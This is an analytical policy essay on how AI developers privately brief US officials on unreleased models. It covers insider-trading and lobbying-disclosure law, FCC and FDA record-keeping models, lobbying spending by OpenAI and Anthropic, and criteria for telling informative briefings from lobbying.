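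The most valuable information may be what officials themselves plan to do. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to keep foreigners away from Fable 5, several officials knew about the order at least hours before the public did. If Anthropic had been publicly traded then, they could have made a lot of money by betting against its shares.

The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider-trading law covers members of Congress, their staff and executive-branch employees. They owe a duty of trust to the government and the public, and may not use important nonpublic information from their jobs for private profit. The duty applies whichever company's shares they trade, so an official could break the law by trading in Amazon after a briefing from Anthropic. The Act also bars members and senior officials from buying shares in an initial public offering on terms unavailable to the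 general public. This rule covered Anthropic's offering in November.

The Act does not stop officials from owning shares in AI companies. A separate criminal law bars executive-branch employees, other than the president and vice president, from working on matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings. That law does not apply to members of Congress. Under the STOCK Act, members and senior officials must report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days. The usual penalty for a late report is $200.

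These reports are hard to use without records of briefings. A report might show that a senator sold Anthropic shares on a Tuesday, but not that the senator had watched a disappointing demonstration the day before. Even investigators with far more access can struggle to prove that a briefing led to a trade. In February 2020, after senators had received closed briefings on the new coronavirus, Richard Burr, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million. The market began to collapse a week later. Burr said he had relied only on public news, and both the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended their investigations without taking action.

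Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted for listed companies in 2000, seldom affects briefings. It bars a company from privately giving important information to brokers, investment advisers, funds, or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. Government officials are not on that list, and the SEC wrote that the rule should not interfere with communications to government agencies. The rule could cover an official who owns shares in the company, but a company can normally assume that officials will obey the law against trading on what they hear.

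A mixed audience is riskier for the company. OpenAI's January 2025 event included policy thinkers and two men who had recently left office. If a listed company held a similar event with guests from investment firms, it would have to either get those guests to agree to keep the information confidential or release it to the public at the same time.

### How two regulators record private contacts

Some federal agencies that deal with other industries keep records of their private meetings with companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides matters such as who may use which radio frequencies. In most of its rule-making, a company can meet officials privately but must then file a summary of the meeting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds formal meetings with drug makers while they are developing and testing a drug, and writes the minutes itself.

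| | FCC | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The company | The agency |
| Usual deadline | Two business days | 30 days |
| What it contains | Everyone present, with a summary of the data and arguments | The main points discussed, agreements, disagreements and follow-up tasks |
| When the public sees it | Usually within days | Usually after the drug's approval, with trade secrets removed |
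| Biggest gap | Contacts unrelated to an open proceeding | Drugs that never win approval |

The FCC's rule would have been most useful during the dispute over GPT-5.6. Lutnick and Altman spoke on Wednesday 24 June, so OpenAI would have had to file its summary by Friday, the day of the limited launch. The FCC requires more than a list of topics, and generally more than one or two sentences on the arguments. The public would have had OpenAI's signed account of what Lutnick asked for, instead of conflicting versions from unnamed sources. OpenAI would also have had to file any slides, though it could have asked to keep confidential parts from the public.

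The FCC's rule applies only to formal proceedings, and the release of an AI model isn't one. A company that tells the FCC about a new product doesn't have to file anything. The FCC also exempts presentations that involve classified information. To cover a warning like Anthropic's in March 2026, a similar rule would have to apply to any contact about an unreleased model, even if officials weren't deciding anything.

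The FDA's practice better suits the weeks of negotiation that followed. Minutes like the FDA's would record what the officials asked for, what OpenAI agreed to and where they still disagreed, which would explain the "many changes" that Altman mentioned. If the government published the minutes after the general release, they might also settle whether anyone had given the "green light" that the White House denied. FDA officials write the agency's minutes, and if the government did the same here, the public would not have to rely on the company's version.

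The FDA normally keeps its dealings over an unapproved drug confidential. If the minutes of a briefing were likewise kept confidential until the model's release, some might stay secret forever. The research prototype that helped to break into Hugging Face, for example, was never meant for release. Publishing minutes on a fixed date, such as a year after the meeting, would avoid this problem.

### The case for secrecy

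Security is the best reason to keep some of this information secret. In April, hackers could have used a detailed public account of what Mythos had found to locate flaws that software companies had not yet repaired. The danger shrinks once the flaws are repaired, so it usually justifies delaying publication rather than permanent secrecy. Some information stays sensitive for longer, such as which government networks the model broke into and how.

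Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding a company's training methods, and perhaps a model's release date, but not the names of the people who met. Rivals may learn something from knowing that a meeting took place, but they can often find that out from the press.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is harder to assess. A company that expects publicity may bring lawyers and a polished demonstration, and leave out the failures that officials most need to hear about. Drug makers accept minutes because they can't sell a drug without the FDA's approval. An AI company can decline a voluntary briefing, so a strict publication rule might leave officials knowing less. But secrecy doesn't guarantee candor, and without a record, outsiders can't check how candid a company was, as with OpenAI's private briefing on the Hugging Face break-in.

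An agency could reduce this problem by writing minutes of every briefing, asking the company to correct them, and initially keeping them confidential. The company could still speak in confidence, but it would know that investigators or a congressional committee might later compare its statements with the facts. The House members who asked Altman in August what OpenAI had told the government could then have asked the agency too and received the minutes.

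## When a briefing is lobbying

A lobbying report may be the only official trace of a congressional briefing that the public sees for decades. A developer has to report the briefing only if it falls under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which defines lobbying more narrowly than most people do. The New York Times described Altman's early meetings in Washington as a "lobbying blitz", in which he discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, as well as the vice president and cabinet members. Whether those meetings counted as lobbying under the Act depends on whom he talked to, about what, and how much of his working time this took, not on whether he changed anyone's mind. A briefing can therefore influence policy without counting as lobbying.

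### What the Act covers

The Act applies only to contact with a "covered official". In Congress, this means every member and nearly everyone who works for a member, a committee or the leadership. In the executive branch, the Act's text in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* covers the president, the vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, holders of the most senior posts, generals and admirals, and political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs. Most career civil servants are not covered, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) generally excludes career senior executives too.

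Where officials work can matter more than how senior they are. A junior aide in the White House science office is a covered official, while an experienced CAISI tester usually isn't. The Act also doesn't cover state or foreign officials, so OpenAI's briefings for US states and the other Five Eyes countries did not count as lobbying contacts.

A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about certain subjects. These include federal legislation, regulations, executive orders and any other "program, policy, or position" of the government, as well as federal contracts and licenses. A company that lobbies for itself is its own client.

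The definition doesn't require an attempt to persuade. An executive who neutrally explains how a draft rule would affect a model has probably made a lobbying contact, while one who enthusiastically shows off the model without mentioning government policy arguably has not. This distinction is hard to maintain in a meeting, because an official who has just seen a powerful model is likely to ask whether the government should buy it or restrict it.

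The Act has 19 exceptions. Several could apply to briefings:

- Written information that an official has specifically requested is exempt. A spoken answer to the same question is not.
- A communication is exempt if a subpoena, a law or an agency's action compels it. A voluntary briefing doesn't qualify, but technical updates that a federal contract requires would.
- A request for a meeting is exempt if it does not itself try to influence the official.
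- Testimony to a congressional committee is exempt, and so are public speeches and articles.
- A communication is exempt if the company could not report it without disclosing information that the law protects.

The last exception probably doesn't cover every classified briefing, because lobbying reports are so vague that a company can usually report a contact without revealing anything secret. The exception would fit better if the meeting's existence were itself classified.

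#### Who has to register

Under the Act, a lobbyist is someone who is paid to make more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. Those activities include preparation and research for the contacts. A full-time employee works about 65 days in three months, so 20 percent is about 13 days. Two calls to different officials on the same day count as two contacts, so for most executives, whether they count as lobbyists depends on the time test.

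A company must register if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The threshold was $14,000 until the end of 2024, according to the law-firm article *LDA's registration thresholds increase for lobbyist employers and lobbying firms* (Inside Political Law, 2025). An outside lobbying firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying.

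The leading AI developers exceed these amounts many times over, but money alone doesn't trigger registration. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the example of two lawyers who work for the same client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time on lobbying, and the other spends 25 percent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm doesn't have to register, however much it earns from the work. An AI startup could avoid registration in the same way if its chief executive gave the briefings and an assistant did most of the preparation.

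#### What a quarterly report contains

A registered company files a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report lists the company's approximate lobbying costs, its lobbyists' names, the issues they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The company doesn't have to name the officials, give the meeting dates or describe what the officials were shown.

Lobbying reports can disclose very little. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, filed on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), OpenAI listed its specific lobbying issues for the computer industry as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Congress's auditors check a sample of such reports, as in GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, but a report can be accurate and still uninformative.

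Companies can also use definitions from tax law for their executive-branch lobbying. These cover fewer officials but more kinds of activity. Two developers could therefore hold identical meetings at the White House and report them differently.

### Three hypothetical briefings

If a chief executive shows an unreleased model to the commerce secretary and asks for quick approval, that is a lobbying contact, because the secretary is a covered official and the request concerns government policy. It would still be one if the White House were right that no approval is necessary, because the chief executive would still be asking the government to take a favorable position.

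Altman, the chief executive, is probably not a lobbyist. He planned to see two cabinet secretaries in late July 2026, which would have met the requirement of more than one contact. But he would also have needed to spend about 13 working days on lobbying in three months. His staff said he visits Washington at least once a quarter, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, and a few short visits might not add up to 13 days, even with preparation.

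A company that is already registered must include the cost of such a visit in its quarterly total, because the 20 percent test determines who is a lobbyist, not which costs to report. The company doesn't have to name the chief executive, and it has to list the Commerce Department only if one of its lobbyists also contacted the department. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the report that the meeting took place.

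If a registered lobbyist arranges a demonstration for committee staff, the invitation alone may be exempt, but the time spent on it still counts as lobbying activity if it supports a later lobbying contact. If the lobbyist mentions a bill during the demonstration, that is a lobbying contact. The company would report the lobbyist's name, the chamber contacted, and a topic such as artificial intelligence, but it would not have to identify the committee or mention the demonstration. If the lobbyist also met other staff in that chamber about AI that quarter, the report could be the same with or without the demonstration.

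A company will usually have nothing to report when its engineers show a model to career cyber staff. Most of the roughly 50 federal employees at OpenAI's demonstration in April 2026 were probably not covered officials, so the company could have discussed a sale with them without making a lobbying contact. The same conversation would have been a lobbying contact if it had been with an employee of the White House's national cyber director or with the head of the NSA, who is a general.

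This gap matters because career staff often write the technical assessments that political appointees rely on. A company that convinces the staff may not need to lobby the appointees.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Anthropic and OpenAI have both increased their lobbying sharply. The first-quarter figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic's annual totals come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and OpenAI's come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

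| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| All of 2025 | $3.1 million | Nearly $3 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

Spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a nonprofit that investigates government, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined total of about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which the companies' own totals should already include. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total.

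The issues Anthropic lobbied on changed with its disputes. In the first quarter of 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, it listed defense procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", along with national security, export controls and energy infrastructure. In the second quarter it focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It also reported lobbying on health care and on funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program.

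Its lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury that quarter, Axios reported. That quarter also included Amodei's April meeting with Wiles and Bessent, the May demonstration for House members, and the June talks over Fable 5. The report doesn't show which of these, if any, the lobbyists took part in. The Treasury entry could refer to Mythos, export controls or something else.

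The issues OpenAI listed hardly changed. Press summaries of its reports for both quarters mention copyright, cybersecurity, and cloud computing and infrastructure, all of which it had listed at the end of 2025. Yet in the second quarter the company demonstrated a hacking model, previewed GPT-5.6 and negotiated limits on its release. The list gave no indication that the government had asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

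Lobbying budgets are also a poor guide to who gives briefings. Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and still led the large technology companies a year later with $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), but there is no known case of it privately briefing officials on an unreleased model. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, counts 324 lobbyists working for six technology companies and accuses the industry of "buying their way into the room". That may be true of some meetings, but many agencies asked Anthropic for Mythos because of what the model could do.

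### Briefings and requests side by side

The law can't settle whether a briefing works as lobbying in practice. One way to investigate is to compare the dates of briefings with what the company wanted from the government at the time. OpenAI's briefings show the clearest pattern.

| Briefing | OpenAI's request at about that time | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, 30 January 2025 | Support for American AI and the computing infrastructure it needs | President Trump had already endorsed a large data center project involving OpenAI |
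| GPT-5.6, late May to June 2026 | No mandatory approval of new models; more money for testing | Trump's order had already ruled out mandatory approval; officials then asked OpenAI to limit the model |
| Probably Astra, planned for 29 and 30 July 2026 | Faster review, according to press reports | Officials reviewed the model, and OpenAI released it on 3 September |

The preview and the request were most closely linked in January 2025. OpenAI announced the event in its own policy proposals, and the same executives presented the product and argued for more computing power. But the event can't have won Trump's initial support for the Stargate data center project, because he and Altman had announced Stargate nine days earlier.

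In June 2026, while OpenAI was showing GPT-5.6 to agencies, Altman visited Washington with a list of requests. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that he opposed requiring developers to get government approval before a release and wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI also sought a larger role for CAISI, more openness about government test results, and more oversight of models that improve themselves.

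Not all of these requests were for lighter regulation. Altman told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile Trump's order with OpenAI's proposals, which the outlet says included mandatory review of models. OpenAI could support mandatory review and still oppose mandatory approval if companies had to let the government test a model but could release it without permission. Even so, OpenAI had a financial interest in preferring review to approval, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a requirement that delayed new models could have reduced its profits.

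The previews may have helped Altman's case by showing that OpenAI would cooperate without a legal requirement. He visited one day after Trump signed the order, too late to influence its text, but OpenAI could still try to shape the details of the review, which were undecided. In Congress he met leaders of both parties, including Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. Semafor's reporters doubted that Congress would pass an AI law that year.

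The Next Web expected Altman to push for quick approval of the model he was previewing in July. If he did, the product and the request were closely connected. The outlet also reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake in the company to ease political pressure. But a reviewer needs to know what a model can do, so the same presentation could have both informed the review and promoted a quick decision.

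#### Why timing proves little

A company that often briefs officials and often asks them for things will sometimes do both in the same month by chance. If it makes four policy requests a year at random times, a briefing has about a 27 percent chance of falling within two weeks of at least one of them. With twelve requests, the chance is about 62 percent.

Briefings and lobbying are even more likely to overlap because their dates aren't random. Executives put several meetings into one trip to save time. A new model gives a developer reason both to brief officials and to worry about rules that could delay it. Government deadlines can also cause overlap. The late-July meetings came just before the agencies had to finish the review framework, which gave officials reason to want information and companies reason to offer advice.

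A company's internal plan for the briefing would be better evidence, as would a change in its behavior when it had nothing to ask for. If OpenAI briefed officials just as often when it wanted nothing from them, its policy requests would be a weaker explanation for the briefings. The public record is too incomplete to test this, because reporters are more likely to notice a briefing during a policy fight.

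### Evidence that briefings are more than lobbying

After several briefings, officials acted against the companies' wishes. They opposed wider access to Mythos, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and put export controls on Fable 5. If the companies were seeking lighter treatment through these briefings, they had little success.

This evidence is limited because lobbying can fail. Anthropic may have expected its openness to earn goodwill and misjudged how officials would react. The Mythos briefings also helped Anthropic, in part by giving agencies a reason to want its dispute with the Pentagon settled. An administration official accused the company of "fear tactics". But a company interested only in avoiding restrictions would have had good reason to say less about what its model could do.

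The restrictions may also explain some of the increase in lobbying. Axios describes a "scramble to negotiate" after the export controls made Anthropic's models unavailable.

Officials initiated some of the contacts, such as Vance and Bessent's call with technology executives and the House Homeland Security Committee's first approach to Amodei. When an official requests a meeting, it is less likely that the company arranged it to lobby, but the company can still use it to lobby.

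The most important argument for briefings is that officials can't prepare for a model they know nothing about. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that governments are so far behind that they "often don't know what questions to ask". Industry knows things that outsiders don't about new capabilities and the reliability of tests, and he thinks rules written without this knowledge could fail or do harm. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group tied to a political fund that supports the AI industry, similarly calls keeping developers at arm's length a "dangerous fantasy".

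Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes corporate influence on government, replies that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". But he also wants the government to collect as much information from them as possible. He and Chilukuri therefore agree that developers should tell officials what they know, but disagree about how much influence developers should have over what officials do next.

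Officials could separate the demonstration from the policy advice by learning about a model in one meeting and hearing the developer's proposals, along with those of its critics, in another. This would make requests for policy easier to recognize, though the developer could still affect which rules seem necessary by choosing which dangers to show.

### Altman as expert and stakeholder

In 2023, Altman was proposing licensing and safety tests for AI. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that year, "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder." The newspaper reported her concern that such rules could benefit established companies like OpenAI, which could more easily afford to comply than small rivals.

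By 2026, Altman had changed his position and opposed a requirement for government approval. Schaake's objection to licensing no longer applied, but her more general point still did. OpenAI could have gained in 2023 from rules that burdened smaller competitors, and it could gain in 2026 from avoiding delays. That doesn't prove Altman changed his mind for business reasons. Three years of experience with AI and with the government could also have persuaded him that licensing was a bad idea.

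OpenAI told The New York Times that it wanted to close the knowledge gap between Silicon Valley and Washington and help shape regulation. Makanju, its policy chief at the time, said the company didn't want AI to be "like previous technological revolutions" and that Altman tried to accept as many meetings as possible because the period was so important. This partly answers Schaake by giving a public reason for the meetings, but OpenAI is a stakeholder because it wants to help shape regulation.

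The company was more direct in 2025, when Lehane called its technology "our best lobbyist". Anthropic has answered similar criticism with Clark's argument that the government needs to know about systems that affect national security. Both companies may be sincere and still emphasize what serves their own interests.

Some lawmakers saw this risk early. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called it "nice" that Altman had testified but warned colleagues against being "too laudatory" of his company. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was more enthusiastic and praised Altman for having a conversation with senators instead of repeating talking points. An informal conversation can teach officials more than a prepared speech, but it can also make them forget that the expert has something to gain.

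Outside experts could reduce this dependence, though many have interests of their own. Some work for rival developers, and others receive money from the industry or campaign for stricter rules. POGO points out that some AI companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Officials can learn from people on every side if they know what each wants.

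### How to judge a briefing

To judge whether a briefing was mainly lobbying, an observer can start with who asked for it. OpenAI organized its January 2025 event and chose the guests, which suggests promotion. Vance and Bessent's call suggests the opposite. The House Homeland Security Committee is a mixed case, because it first asked for public testimony and the companies then moved towards private meetings. The first letter or email is therefore more informative than a later statement that officials "welcomed" the briefing.

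Sharing results that weaken the company's own case is a useful sign that a briefing is meant to inform officials rather than lobby them. A frightening hacking demonstration doesn't necessarily qualify, because it also advertises the model. Disclosures of failed safeguards, unsuccessful attempts and internal incidents are more convincing. If Altman told officials in July about security incidents that OpenAI had not yet made public, that would be good evidence that he was trying to inform them, since it would have given them a reason to slow the release. There is no public record of whether he did.

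A policy request is easier to look for. Companies often publish their proposals, and a quarterly lobbying report may confirm that they lobbied on the same subject. The connection between the briefing and the request is stronger if the same person demonstrates the model and asks for the policy, or if the request concerns that model's release. It is weaker if the request had been public for months and the presenters were engineers who never mentioned it. A request gives officials a reason to check whether the company left out facts that would support a different policy, even if everything it told them is true.

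Equal access for critics and rivals makes one-sided claims easier to catch. The January 2025 audience included a reporter and at least one skeptic, Oren Cass. In April 2026 the House committee's staff heard from OpenAI and Anthropic separately on the same day, so they could compare the two accounts. A developer can reasonably refuse to let a competitor watch an unreleased model at work, but officials can still invite the competitor to a separate meeting or have CAISI repeat the demonstration with tasks the developer didn't choose.
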